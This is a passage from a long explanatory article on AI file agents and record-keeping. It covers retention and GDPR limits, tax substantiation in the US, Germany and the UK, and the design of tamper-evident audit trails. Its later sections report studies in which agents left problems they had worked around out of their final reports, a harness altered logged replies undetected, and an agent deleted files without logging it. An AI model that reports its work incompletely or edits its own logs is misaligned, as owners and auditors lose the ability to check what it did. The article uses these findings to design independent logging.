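| AI output | A record if the agency keeps it, or should keep it, as evidence or for its information | Always a record |
| Prompts | Records if staff save them in an agency system and use them officially | Usually disposable, but kept if they help explain an important record |
| Drafts and working material | Often not records; if they are, often disposable once the later record exists | Usually disposable if the final record is routine |
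| Decisions by an AI system | More likely to be records if the agency relies on them | The more the agency relies on the system, the more supporting records it should keep |

The Australian guidance is better suited to agents because it calls for more documentation when people do less of the work. If nobody has reviewed an AI-generated record, the agency should label it as such in the metadata. If staff can't capture the prompts and sources they would need as evidence, the agency should reconsider using AI for the task. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a post from RIMPA, an Australian records-management association, applies this reasoning to agents that decide which records to keep or destroy, and argues that each step must stay visible.

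### Why not keep everything?

Never deleting anything would prevent most accidental losses, but other laws limit how long people may keep some files.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organizations from keeping personal data in a form that identifies people for longer than they need it. People can also ask an organization to erase data about them. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it doesn't apply to a family's photo collection, but a freelancer in the EU who keeps clients' emails must follow it. Troutman Pepper Locke, a US law firm, warns that preserving too much can conflict with data-protection rules in some places, and advises companies to limit how long they keep consumers' personal information when no preservation duty applies.

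The GDPR's right to erasure conflicts less with the duty to keep records than it seems to, because it has exceptions for data that an organization needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. If, during the dispute, Per at the bakery asked a designer in the EU to erase every email that mentions him, the designer could refuse to erase the emails about the extra work. The exception for legal claims wouldn't justify keeping unrelated messages about Per's holidays, or the whole mailbox for years after the case ended.

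Agents make this harder because they create more copies. A careful owner backs up the files before a tidy-up, the agent's session history may contain passages from them, and a summary may repeat those passages. If the owner later has to erase one person's data, deleting the original email leaves these copies in place.

Anything the owner keeps can also become evidence for the other side. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the court held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts and outputs, even though a company lawyer had supposedly asked for it. A log that shows an agent misfiling receipts could also embarrass its owner. A log is still worth keeping, because it may also be the owner's best defence. But K&L Gates points out that keeping too much creates "burden and risk", and a business with years of unneeded logs may have to pay lawyers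 to search them.

The committee behind Rule 37(e) noted that fear of severe sanctions had led companies to spend too much on preservation, which is partly why it limited the harshest measures to intentional losses. The duty requires reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, so a business can keep deleting old files on a normal schedule as long as it keeps the relevant ones. In a recent case described in Reed Smith's *Routine Video Overwriting Defeats Spoliation Claim*, the court accepted an employer's routine overwriting of surveillance video. But a business can't use its schedule as a pretext for destroying damaging evidence. ACEDS describes a company whose chief information officer testified that one purpose of its deletion policy was to get rid of "bad emails", and the court called the company's efforts to preserve evidence lackluster.

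For `Studio`, this means keeping the bakery's files, a list of their old paths and the agent's session history until the dispute ends, while other old files follow their usual schedule. A list of paths and hashes contains much less personal data than a full backup, so the designer can justify keeping it for longer. It still contains some, because a file name such as `RE Per sick leave.eml` reveals something about Per even after the designer has deleted the email.

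## What happens to tax records when an agent tidies them?

Taxpayers have to keep records even when there is no dispute. In a lawsuit over a lost file, the party that needed the file would have to show that the loss hurt its case, but in a tax audit the taxpayer usually has to prove each expense. The tax authority can refuse any expense without proof, so an agent that loses a receipt can cost its owner money even if nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing.

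Section 6001 of the US tax code (GovInfo, *Chapter 61—Information and Returns*) requires taxpayers to keep the records that the Treasury prescribes. Taxpayers must keep these records for as long as the contents could matter for tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax, so a designer who filed a 2025 return in April 2026 needs to keep the records until at least April 2029. The designer needs to keep records longer for equipment that is still being written off.

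### When a scan can replace the paper

The IRS lets people throw away paper receipts and keep scans if they meet the conditions in Revenue Procedure 97-22, the IRS's *Guidance Offered on Electronic Records* (1997). The storage system must copy documents accurately and completely, and it must have reasonable controls to prevent and detect unauthorized changes and deletions. The taxpayer must be able to find any document and print a legible copy, and must test the system before destroying the originals. The ruling is still in use. PolicyRisk's *IRS Reviews Rules for Keeping Digital Tax Records* (2026) reports that in March the IRS asked for comments on its paperwork requirements.

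The ruling allows a faithful copy to replace an original, but it doesn't allow an agent to type the date and amount of each receipt into a spreadsheet and then delete the scans, because the spreadsheet is only a summary.

The ruling also requires cross-references that provide an "audit trail between the general ledger and the source document(s)". Suppose line 212 of the designer's accounts records the sample paper and gives the receipt's location as `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf`. If the agent moves the scan to `Receipts/2025`, the path in line 212 no longer leads to the receipt.

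The IRS asks only for an index that works about as well as a reasonable paper filing system. Dated receipts in a folder for each year could easily meet that standard, while a folder full of names like `scan0042.pdf` might not. Tidying can therefore improve tax records, as long as the agent updates references to the files.

A companion ruling, Revenue Procedure 98-25, covers data meant for a computer to process, such as accounting entries, and excludes scans of paper. According to the IRS's *Automated records* (1998), it applies to every taxpayer with assets of at least $10 million, and to smaller ones if some of the required information exists only as data. The ruling could therefore cover the designer, whose individual journeys are listed only in a hidden sheet of `mileage_2025.xlsx`.

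Under this ruling, data must be detailed enough to identify each transaction and must add up to the totals in the books and on the tax return. A taxpayer who finds that data is lost, damaged or materially inaccurate must promptly tell the IRS and propose a plan to restore it. Few freelancers are likely to know this. If an agent replaced the list of journeys with monthly totals, the designer might have to report the loss.

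### Expenses that a court may estimate

A taxpayer who loses a receipt can sometimes still claim the deduction. George M. Cohan, a Broadway star, spent heavily on travel and entertaining but kept no accounts. In 1930 a federal appeals court ruled that the tax authorities should estimate the amount instead of allowing nothing. Under this *Cohan rule*, a court satisfied that someone had a deductible expense may estimate the amount if it has some basis for doing so, but it leans against a taxpayer who caused the uncertainty.

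*Branch v. Commissioner*, a Tax Court case from June 2026, shows how much money can depend on having a basis for an estimate. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Medicaid Gross Receipts, Cohan Estimations, and the Limits of Professional Reliance* (2026) describes the owner of a care business who had put many business costs on a personal credit card. For 2015, she gave the court a spreadsheet that sorted the charges into categories. The court removed some items and allowed $35,000 of the remaining $116,663, or 30%. For 2016 and 2017, her spreadsheets listed only monthly card totals under the heading "AMEX", and the court allowed none of the more than $850,000 she claimed.

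An agent that merges the designer's receipts into a spreadsheet leaves a court something to work from if it keeps a row for each purchase, with the shop, date and category. The designer may have nothing a court can use if the agent keeps only monthly totals.

The Cohan rule doesn't apply to business travel, gifts or certain property that people also use privately, including most cars. For these, Section 274(d), reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, requires the taxpayer to prove the amount, the time and place (for a gift, its date and description), and the business purpose. For a gift, the taxpayer must also prove the business relationship with the recipient. If proof of any of these is missing, the court can't use an estimate instead.

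A neat ledger isn't enough to support a tax deduction. *Cathryn A. Simmons v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Urda, 2026) considered the car expenses of a Kansas City boutique. The owner produced three pages of entries from the accounting program QuickBooks, listing each expense's date, amount, payee and a label such as "gasoline" or "parking". The entries added up exactly to the $12,939 on the tax return. The court allowed none of it because nothing showed how the driving related to the business.

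The Treasury normally expects both a summary of these expenses, such as a log or an expense account, and documentary evidence, such as receipts (Federal Register, 1997). Documentary evidence is generally necessary for lodging and for other expenses of $75 or more. An agent that turns hotel receipts into a spreadsheet and deletes the originals has kept only the summary.

According to Freeman Law's *Sami v. Commissioner, T.C. Memo. 2026-69* (2026), the strict rule does not apply to a vehicle used directly in a business that carries people or goods for pay, so a taxi driver may get an estimate where the designer would not.

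The designer's sample paper is an ordinary supply, so the strict rule doesn't cover it. But suppose `Packaging` held a hotel bill from the designer's trip to see the bakery's printer. The bill proves the amount, date and place, and the folder suggests the purpose. The Treasury regulation, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.274-5T Substantiation requirements. (Temporary)*, accepts circumstantial evidence of business purpose, so the folder could help save the deduction. Moving the bill to `Receipts/2025` would remove that evidence.

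### Who bears the loss when records disappear

The same regulation lets people reconstruct their expenses if they lost their records to a fire, flood, or other event beyond their control. An owner whose agent deleted the receipts would want to use this exception, but an old case suggests that could be difficult.

*Gizzi v. Commissioner* (Hall, 1975) concerned a freight salesman who had written a voucher for each expense with the necessary details. He stored the vouchers at home and moved out when his marriage ran into trouble. Before the audit, someone at the house apparently threw them out by mistake. The court accepted that the records had been adequate but held that their loss wasn't a casualty like a fire or flood. It disallowed the deductions, adding that he hadn't reasonably reconstructed his expenses anyway.

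A more recent case went better for the taxpayer. Dr. Rinker gave her records to a tax preparer to organize for an audit, and he lost them. According to Bradford Tax Institute's *Tax Preparer Loses Records, Taxpayer Pays the IRS* (2007), the court let her use reconstructed evidence and allowed $34,766 of the at least $64,554 in deductions it examined.

An agent's deletion partly resembles both cases. Like Rinker, the designer did not organize the records personally. But the preparer was a licensed professional, while the designer gave a program permission to delete files and could have made a backup first. A court could reasonably conclude that the loss was within the designer's control.

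Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation* reports that in *Beacom*, decided in August 2026, the Tax Court repeated that people who lose records through no fault of their own must still prove their claims. They are expected to look for secondary sources, such as banks and suppliers. Invoices and credit card statements can prove payment, according to The Tax Adviser's *Expenses that could have been substantiated not allowed*. But a card statement usually shows only the shop and the total, so it wouldn't distinguish sample paper from a birthday present.

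### What $12,000 of lost receipts costs

Suppose the agent merges the designer's 2025 receipts into one spreadsheet of monthly totals and deletes the scans. The designer can't recover them, and the IRS disallows $12,000 of expenses. The designer is in the 22% federal income tax bracket both before and after the disallowance.

| | Nothing allowed | 30% allowed, as for 2015 in *Branch* |
|---|---|---|
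| Expenses disallowed | $12,000 | $8,400 |
| Added income tax at 22% | $2,640 | $1,848 |
| Penalty, 20% of the added tax | $528 | $370 |
| Total | $3,168 | $2,218 |

The second column assumes the agent had kept a row for each purchase, including its category. In this example the extra detail is worth $950, though another court might choose a different percentage.

The totals leave out self-employment tax, which would be about $1,700 on $12,000 of extra profit, more than three times the penalty in the table. They also leave out state tax, interest, accountants' fees and any penalty on the self-employment tax. Some deductions that grow with profit would reduce the bill a little.

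The penalty isn't automatic. One ground for it is a substantial understatement of tax, which for most individuals means at least $5,000, so the IRS would probably have to rely on negligence here. Failing to keep adequate records can count as negligence. The designer could claim reasonable cause, but the boutique's owner tried that defence in *Simmons* and lost.

### A mileage log that looks new

The US tax regulation gives much more weight to a trip log made "at or near the time", though the law doesn't strictly require one written on the day of each trip. A log that the driver fills in once a week counts as "at or near the time". A log written later needs much stronger supporting evidence, because people forget details.

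The U.S. Tax Court's *T.C. Memo. 2019-109* (2019) describes a travel log that a property appraiser created late, during the audit. He used Google Maps to calculate the distance to each place he said he had visited. His 2014 spreadsheet listed at least one site visit on every day but one between January and October. The court noted that there was no evidence of where each trip started, and that the spreadsheets didn't show which vehicle he used.

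An agent can make an honest log look made up. Suppose a designer wrote short notes during the year, such as "Lindq, colours" or "printer again". If the agent expands them into full sentences in a consistent style and saves over the file, the log reads better. But the wording and the file's modified date are now both from December 2026. An auditor could reasonably suspect that the designer made up the whole log, and the original notes that would have dispelled that suspicion are gone.

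Merging logs can also hide which activity each entry belongs to. In a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a salesman had combined the miles for his job and his insurance business in one log. The log listed the purpose of every trip as "Sales Calls/Customer Visits", so a reader couldn't tell whether a trip was for his job or his insurance business.

Adding information later can help if the original survives. In a 2024 U.S. Tax Court case, Ms. Chappell had a phone app that recorded most of her trips by GPS and a modified log that included business purposes. According to Western CPE, the court doubted the accuracy of her expenses but used the modified log to allow part of the claim at the standard rate per mile. An agent could similarly put its fuller descriptions in a new file or a separate column and leave the designer's notes unchanged.

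If part of a log is already lost, the rest may still be useful. The regulation gives the example of an interior decorator who kept proper records of her car use for only the first three months of the year. Those records showed 75% business use, and her invoices showed that her business continued at about the same rate, so she could apply the 75% to the whole year.

### Germany: the original content must remain visible

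German law regulates changes to records more directly. Section 146(4) of the Fiscal Code forbids changing an entry or record so that nobody can tell what it originally said. It also forbids changes that leave it unclear whether something was there from the start or was added later. The agent's rewritten mileage log would break both rules.

The Federal Ministry of Finance explains how this applies to computers in its principles for electronic bookkeeping, the *GoBD*. The ministry issued the current version in 2019 and amended it in March 2024 and July 2025. The GoBD apply to freelancers as well as companies, although the ministry takes the size of very small businesses into account. An auditor must be able to follow each transaction from the receipt to the tax return and back.

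Under the GoBD, documents stored in an ordinary file system don't normally count as unalterable unless the business takes additional measures. Someone can overwrite a PDF in a Windows folder and leave no record of the old version. A German designer's `Studio` folder would therefore probably fail this requirement even before an agent touched it. A common solution is a document management system that keeps every version and logs each change. An agent working through such a system would leave the old versions in place, while one working directly on a folder could easily destroy them.

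The Federal Fiscal Court applied similar reasoning to mileage logs in 2005. It held that a computer file is a proper log only if the program prevents later changes or records them openly in the file. An ordinary spreadsheet does neither. A German designer who used `mileage_2025.xlsx` to work out the private use of a business car could lose the right to calculate it that way, even if every entry was correct.

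If the records have serious defects, the German tax office may estimate the taxable income. An estimate under the Cohan rule allows a deduction for an expense that the taxpayer can't fully prove, but a German estimate can also add income that the taxpayer never reported.

Since January 2025, most businesses have had to keep receipts and invoices for eight years instead of ten, but they must still keep their account books for ten.

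### The United Kingdom: keep the data connected

British rules are less strict about the form of a record. A sole trader can usually keep the information from a record, in any form, instead of the record itself. A scan is therefore acceptable, and a spreadsheet might be too, but only if it captures everything. A row reading "14 March, paper, 38.50" leaves out the shop and its VAT details. To reclaim VAT, a business normally needs a valid VAT invoice.

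Self-employed people must keep their records for at least five years after the 31 January deadline for the tax return. The designer's receipt of 14 March 2025 belongs to the tax year that ended on 5 April 2025, so a British designer would have to keep it until at least 31 January 2031. VAT records must normally be kept for six years. The tax authority, HMRC, can charge up to £3,000 for each tax year in which someone fails to keep income tax records. If the missing records also led to a careless mistake on a return, HMRC can charge a further penalty of up to 30% of the extra tax.

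VAT-registered businesses must also keep certain records digitally and connect them through *digital links*. A digital link is an electronic transfer of data between programs or spreadsheets, such as a formula that refers to another workbook or a CSV import. Copying and pasting or retyping a figure doesn't count. HMRC can charge £5 to £15 for each day a business breaks these rules.

Agents could easily break a digital link. If an agent replaced the formula that brings sales figures into the VAT workbook with its result, as one did in an OfficeEditBench task, the total would still be right that day, but the link would be broken. It is less clear whether an agent also breaks the link when it copies a figure from one spreadsheet to another, since this is still copying and pasting even though no person does it by hand. Having the agent write a formula instead would avoid that uncertainty.

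Similar rules for income tax have applied since 6 April 2026 to sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 of income from self-employment and property. The threshold falls to £30,000 in April 2027 and £20,000 in April 2028. Many freelancers who have never registered for VAT will therefore soon need to keep a digital record of each transaction's amount, date and category.

### Electronic invoices and false duplicates

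If an agent prints the designer's `invoice_2025-017.pdf` to a new PDF, perhaps to make all the invoices the same size, the page looks identical but the embedded XML data is gone.

In Germany, the XML is the most important part of the invoice. Since January 2025, an electronic invoice between businesses there has had to contain structured data that software can process, so a plain PDF doesn't qualify. Businesses must already be able to receive such invoices. Those with a turnover above €800,000 have to start sending them in January 2027, and most others a year later. Since the July 2025 amendment, the GoBD have let businesses keep only the structured part, unless the readable page contains extra information relevant to tax. An agent that converts the invoice to a plain PDF therefore destroys the part the business has to keep.

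Under US tax rules, the information in a record matters more than its format. In an example from Revenue Procedure 98-25, a company receives electronic invoices but keeps only the data in its accounts payable system. Neither source includes product descriptions or suppliers' names, so the company must also keep lists that explain the product codes and identify the suppliers. An agent that deletes one of these lists because it looks like an unused spreadsheet could make years of invoice records impossible to interpret.

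Removing duplicates also carries a risk specific to tax. Suppose the designer parked at the bakery twice on the same day and paid $6 each time. The US regulation ordinarily treats each payment as a separate expense. The two receipts differ only in the time printed on them. Their scans would have different hashes, but an agent comparing rows in a spreadsheet would probably remove one.

The opposite mistake, entering one payment twice, also costs money. A restaurant often gives a customer an itemized bill and a card slip for the same payment. If the agent enters both, the designer claims the meal twice. An agent should therefore list possible duplicates and let the owner decide, ideally alongside the bank statement, which shows how many payments there were.

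### Work that an agent can safely do

Agents can do much of the useful work on tax records without changing a single receipt. The IRS suggests giving each document a unique number and keeping a separate database that describes it. For two of the designer's files, an agent could write:

| No. | Line in accounts | File | Purpose | Source of the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 212 | `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf` | Sample paper for the packaging job | Folder name; designer to confirm |
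| 32 | 240 | `Studio/Accounts/2025/invoice_2025-017.pdf` | Income from the packaging job | The invoice |

This index links the accounts to the receipt and records the business purpose while the designer still remembers it. The last column shows an auditor which statements came from the document and which the agent inferred. The agent could also list entries that have no receipt, while the shop may still be able to supply a copy.

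The designer should save the index with the records, in a common format. Under Revenue Procedure 97-22, the IRS treats electronic records as destroyed if the taxpayer no longer has the software needed to meet the procedure's requirements, unless the records remain available in another acceptable way. An index that exists only in an agent's session or in an app the designer has stopped paying for may not help in an audit.

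The GoBD also allow indexing and notes, as long as the document can still be seen in its original state. If a business converts a document to an in-house format, it generally has to keep both versions, link them and label the converted one. It can discard the original only if the conversion loses no content and doesn't limit what an auditor's software can analyse. An agent would have to check both conditions for every file, so keeping the original is usually easier.

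## What must an audit trail record?

Even an owner who keeps every original will sometimes want an agent to rename or move files. The audit trail should record enough for the owner to restore the earlier state, and for someone who trusts neither the agent nor the owner, such as a tax auditor or the bakery's lawyer, to check what happened.

Undoing a change and verifying a record require different information. To put `scan0042.pdf` back, the designer needs little more than its old path. But the bakery's lawyer has no reason to trust a list of old paths that the designer could have typed yesterday. A hash would help the lawyer check a copy, but nobody can rebuild a deleted file from a hash, so when an agent edits or deletes something, the trail must also record where a copy is saved.

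### The fields of an entry

To reverse a change, the owner needs to know the operation, the old and new paths, and the file's earlier dates and permissions. With hashes from before and after the change, the owner can check whether the contents are the same and whether the right file has been restored.

An outsider also needs the time, the person and agent responsible, and the instruction in the person's own words, because "tidy this up" and "put all receipts in one folder" authorize different things. The entry should include the AI model and version, so that if the designer later learns that one version often misread dates, they can find every file it renamed.

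The agent's stated reason matters most when it explains a new name, because the name alone doesn't show where any date in it came from. For example, fialr's *Reorganization*, the documentation for a file-organizing program, describes names that start with the document's own date, or with the file's modified date if the program can't find one.

An audit trail can easily record approval badly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation from a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment. Zhao concludes that the firm's claim fails because an approval has to cover the exact details of the action, and something outside the agent's control has to record it.

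One approval can still cover many actions. The designer could approve a list of 180 moves at once, as long as each log entry identifies that list by its hash. The hash would change if the agent added a move afterwards. But the log wouldn't show whether the designer had read the list.

Some proposed standards require less detail. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires a log to name the requested action but not its details, such as an email's recipient. A file agent could meet that requirement by recording that it moved a file, without recording the file's old or new location.

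Suppose the agent shows the designer a plan for all six files and the designer approves it. The table gives the full entry for the receipt; the agent, model and hashes are invented. The last column names the best source for each field. The *file layer* is the part of the system that carries out file operations, such as the operating system or a tool that the agent has to use.

| Field | Entry | Best source |
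|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 1; 1 December 2026, 10:00:07 UTC | File layer |
| Person responsible | The designer, signed in as `studio-owner` | Approval step |
| Agent | FileHelper 2.3 | Agent's harness |
| Model and version | Example Model 4, version of 18 November 2026 | Agent's harness |
| Instruction | "tidy this up" | Agent's harness |
| Operation | Move and rename | File layer |
| Old path | `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf` | File layer |
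| New path | `Studio/Receipts/2025/2025-03-14_receipt_paper.pdf` | File layer |
| Hash before | `7d1f…c3a8` | File layer |
| Hash after | `7d1f…c3a8` | File layer |
| Dates before | Created and modified 14 March 2025, 18:22 | File layer |
| Stated reason | "Receipt for paper. The printed date is illegible, so the name uses the modified date." | Agent |
| Approval | Plan `4be2…91d0`, approved at 09:58:40 | Approval step |
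| Result | Old path empty; file with the same hash at the new path | File layer |
| Hash of this entry | `a31c…` | File layer |

An auditor who reads this entry can see that 14 March is the scan date and may not be the purchase date.

### Three existing models

Engineers and archivists already have models for describing events like this one. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* standard (2013) has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, an *activity* uses or produces entities, and an *agent* is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility. PROV's agents can be people, organizations or software, so the designer and the AI agent both count as agents.

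Under PROV, moving something can produce a new entity. In W3C's example, a car is driven from Boston to Cambridge, and "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities. The receipt in `Packaging` and the receipt in `Receipts/2025` can likewise be two entities, even though their hashes are identical. PROV can also express delegation, in which the AI agent acts for the designer, who keeps some of the responsibility.

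PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no specific place for a prompt or a model's settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds both, along with the model's responses and each use of a tool. Its test case was a metal 3D printer whose settings an AI model chooses layer by layer, so one bad decision can affect every later layer. The recorded links let users trace a bad result back to its prompt, or find everything a bad decision affected. For the designer, similar links could lead from a misread date to the file's name, and from there to the line in the accounts that used it.

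Digital archives use PREMIS, a standard for recording what they do to files. The Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015) covers objects, events, agents and rights. Each event must have an identifier, a type, and a date and time, but its details and outcome are optional. A record that said "No. 1, renamed, 1 December 2026, 10:00" would include all the mandatory information about the event but not the file's old name.

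PREMIS is more helpful with edits. It treats objects as unchangeable, so an action that alters a file creates a new, related object, according to the Society of American Archivists' *Preservation Metadata Implementation Strategies (PREMIS)*. If an agent corrected the mileage log, the trail would describe the original log, the corrected one, and how they are related.

In *Positioning paradata*, Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023) want archivists to document how AI tools processed records by describing the tools, their effects, the purpose and mandate for using them, and the people who chose and applied them. They call this information *paradata*, a term that first meant information about how researchers gathered survey data, such as respondents' keystrokes. They argue that ISO's standard for records metadata assumes people do this processing, so it is unclear where an AI tool's actions belong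 in it.

They also expect two practical problems. Records can become separated from their paradata, for example if the designer emailed the renamed receipt to an accountant without the log. The company that sells an AI tool may also keep details of how it works secret.

| In the receipt's entry | W3C PROV | PREMIS | Paradata |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt at its old and new paths | Two entities | An object | The record that the tool processed |
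| The renaming | An activity | An event | The tool's effect |
| The designer and the AI agent | Two agents, one acting for the other | Agents | The user and the tool |
| The instruction and the approved plan | A plan | Optional event detail | Purpose and mandate |
| The check after the move | An added attribute | Optional event outcome | Evidence of the tool's effect |
| What the old folder meant | No specific field | No specific field | No specific field |

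The last row shows the most important gap for a reorganized folder. A trail can record that the receipt was in a folder with a contract, a draft and an email, and PROV's structure for collections could represent that folder. But a list of the folder's files doesn't show that the designer bought the paper for the bakery's job.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents' provenance, identifies a related gap in PROV, which can describe how someone made one item from another but can't directly express that one item supports or contradicts another. For example, it can't directly express that the signed contract contradicts the draft on the payment period. The designer could fill both gaps with a short note, as in Duranti and Guercio's record profile, but the agent would have to ask for it while the designer still remembers.

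### Making later changes visible

An ordinary log is a file like any other, and anyone who can edit it can change its history. A *hash chain* makes such changes easier to detect. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the text of entry i, `H` is the hash function, `||` joins two pieces of data, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the designer's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

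| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash if someone changes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved the receipt | `a31c` | `a31c` |
| 2 | Deleted the draft contract | `5e90` | `0b7d` |
| 3 | Moved the client's email | `c842` | `91fa` |

Suppose the designer rewrites entry 2 as a move to hide the deletion. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will get `0b7d` for that entry instead of the stored `5e90`. If the designer also replaces the stored hash, entry 3 no longer matches, because `c842` depended on `5e90`.

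However, the hash function isn't secret, so someone who holds the whole log can change entry 2, recompute every hash from there to the end, and produce a chain that verifies. Removing the last entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain.

To prevent this, someone else has to hold the latest hash. If the designer had emailed `c842` to an accountant on 1 December, a rebuilt log ending in `91fa` wouldn't match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission and logging system for AI agents, warns that only an outside copy of the latest hash can reveal a rewrite of the whole log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that a company keeps on its own systems may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the company.

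A trusted timestamp is another way to establish what the log contained at a particular time. The designer sends the latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time and never sees the log. If the designer rebuilds the log in January, the new version can get only a January timestamp. A dishonest owner could still timestamp two versions on the same day and later show the more convenient one, so it helps if another person has a copy of the hash.

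These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains for timestamping to Haber and Stornetta, who published the idea in 1991. Some recent systems publish the hashes on a blockchain at intervals, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends this approach. For six files, emailing the hashes to the accountant is probably enough.

The law requires little of this so far. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that the Act doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A freelancer's file agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

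### Why the agent shouldn't be the only source

A hash chain protects only the entries that somebody wrote. If an agent deletes a draft contract without logging the deletion, the other entries still form a valid chain. Zhao proves this in general by comparing two possible histories that differ only in one unlogged action. Both produce the same log, so nobody can tell from the log alone which happened.

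In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit a model's reply from 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others. The harness's own hash chain still verified on all 28. Separate software kept a second log of the model's messages, the processes that ran and the files that changed, and this log exposed all 28 alterations. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

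For file work, the file layer is the natural second source, because every rename has to pass through it whatever the agent reports. fialr describes a program that hashes the file, moves it, hashes it again and stores both values in an append-only table. The program also attaches the old name and path to the file as extended attributes, though some kinds of copying lose them. An agent that can use the terminal can move files without going through such a program, so the owner then has to block that route or use a log from the operating system.

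The file layer can't supply the whole audit entry because it doesn't receive the instruction or reason for a rename, and it may attribute the change to the owner's account instead of the agent. It is best to keep both the file layer's log and the agent's log and compare them. If a change appears only in the file layer's log, the agent failed to report it, while a change that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

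Most owners will read the agent's final message but neither log. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that message can leave out. The researchers had coding agents fix bugs in software projects whose instruction files named a folder that had since moved. They left the outdated instruction in place in some runs and corrected or removed it in others. They did 732 runs with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

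The agents followed the outdated instruction in 133 runs. They found the right place in 130 of these, but only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the outdated instruction. No agent corrected it or suggested correcting it in the final report. In one project, Haiku often noted while working that the folders didn't match the instructions, but only one of the 55 final reports from both models mentioned this.

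The agents' reports depended partly on when they found the problem. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet usually discovered a missing test folder while checking its own repair, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of them. In another 20 runs, it discovered the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned the folder.

This doesn't show that the agents were hiding anything. Their task was to fix a bug, and they nearly always did. But an agent that tidied `Studio` could similarly leave out problems it had worked around. It might report that the folder is in order without mentioning that two different scans had the same name, or that it couldn't read the date on a receipt.

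Mehtiyev and colleagues also found that a harness can record a failed command as a success. In 64 of 80 runs, an outdated command ran no tests at least once because its folder no longer existed. The harness marked none of these calls as errors because the agents had passed the output to a second command, which worked, and the system reported only the second command's status. A file trail can avoid this mistake by recording the result of a disk check after each move, as the "Result" field in the receipt's entry does.

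An agent's stated reason can also be incomplete. The outdated path came from the instruction file, but the agents mentioned that file in only 2 of the 133 runs before first using the path. An entry should therefore label the reason as the agent's own explanation.

### Size, privacy and logs nobody reads

If each entry takes about a kilobyte, a log of file changes for 10,000 files would take about 10 megabytes. A log of everything the agent read and wrote takes far more space. *KYA* (2026) describes one that keeps prompts, responses, messages between agents, people's approvals and the full details of each tool call. In some of the tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside log needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but in practice it was 2.78 times. It was larger because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the log kept each version.

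The fuller log is also a greater privacy risk, because it may contain text from every document the agent opened. It can become a record that the owner has to keep, or evidence that an opponent can demand. *aiAuthZ* partly solves this by encrypting the private contents and erasing them after a set period, while keeping the entries themselves. Each entry's hash is computed from a hash of the contents, not from the encrypted text, so the chain still verifies after the erasure. But someone might guess a short item such as a file name by hashing likely names and comparing the results, unless the system adds a secret random value before hashing.

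A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) notes that provenance data become harder to analyse as the work grows, and proposes letting people ask questions in plain language, which an AI model answers by searching the data. This is convenient, but the answer is another AI summary, which can leave things out, so it should cite the log entries it came from.

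Many owners would get more from a short list of exceptions that ordinary software produces after each job. It could include every deletion, every unapproved change, every file whose contents changed during a move, and every new name with an uncertain date. For the designer's three log entries, the list would have two lines, one for the deleted draft and one for the date on the receipt.

### Content credentials

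A file can also carry its own provenance. *Content credentials* follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera, an editing program or an AI tool adds a signed statement of how it made or changed the file, and a hash ties the statement to the file's contents.

*Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), written for a group of libraries, archives and museums led by the Library of Congress, asks how to document an AI model as the creator or modifier of an item when people often can't reproduce the model's exact output. Murray and Sternfeld don't expect any single standard to solve this problem. A valid credential also doesn't prove that the signer's statement is true.

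Credentials would be most useful when an agent edits or merges files, because they can list the files that went into the result. If an agent combined the draft and signed contracts, the new file's credential could list both. But embedding a credential changes a file's bytes, so the designer's scan would no longer match its earlier hash. Storing the credential outside the file avoids this, but the two can then become separated. Converting a file can also remove its credential.

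A credential describes only one file, which is its main limitation for a tidy-up. A credential on the receipt could record which scanner made the scan and when, and would still be valid after the agent moved the receipt to `Receipts/2025`. It wouldn't show that the receipt had been in the bakery's folder, or what else was there.

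## How can an agent reorganize files and keep the original order?

A good audit trail lets the designer put a misfiled receipt back, but it is better not to move the receipt at all. An agent can often leave files in their folders and build the arrangement people want as an overlay of links, tags or an index, much like Galloway's virtual orders. Some files on a working computer still have to move, so the agent also needs a record of the old arrangement and a backup it can't damage.

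### The procedure

```
goal = ask("What do you want to be able to find?")
fixed = files that are signed, filed, under a hold, or sources for tax
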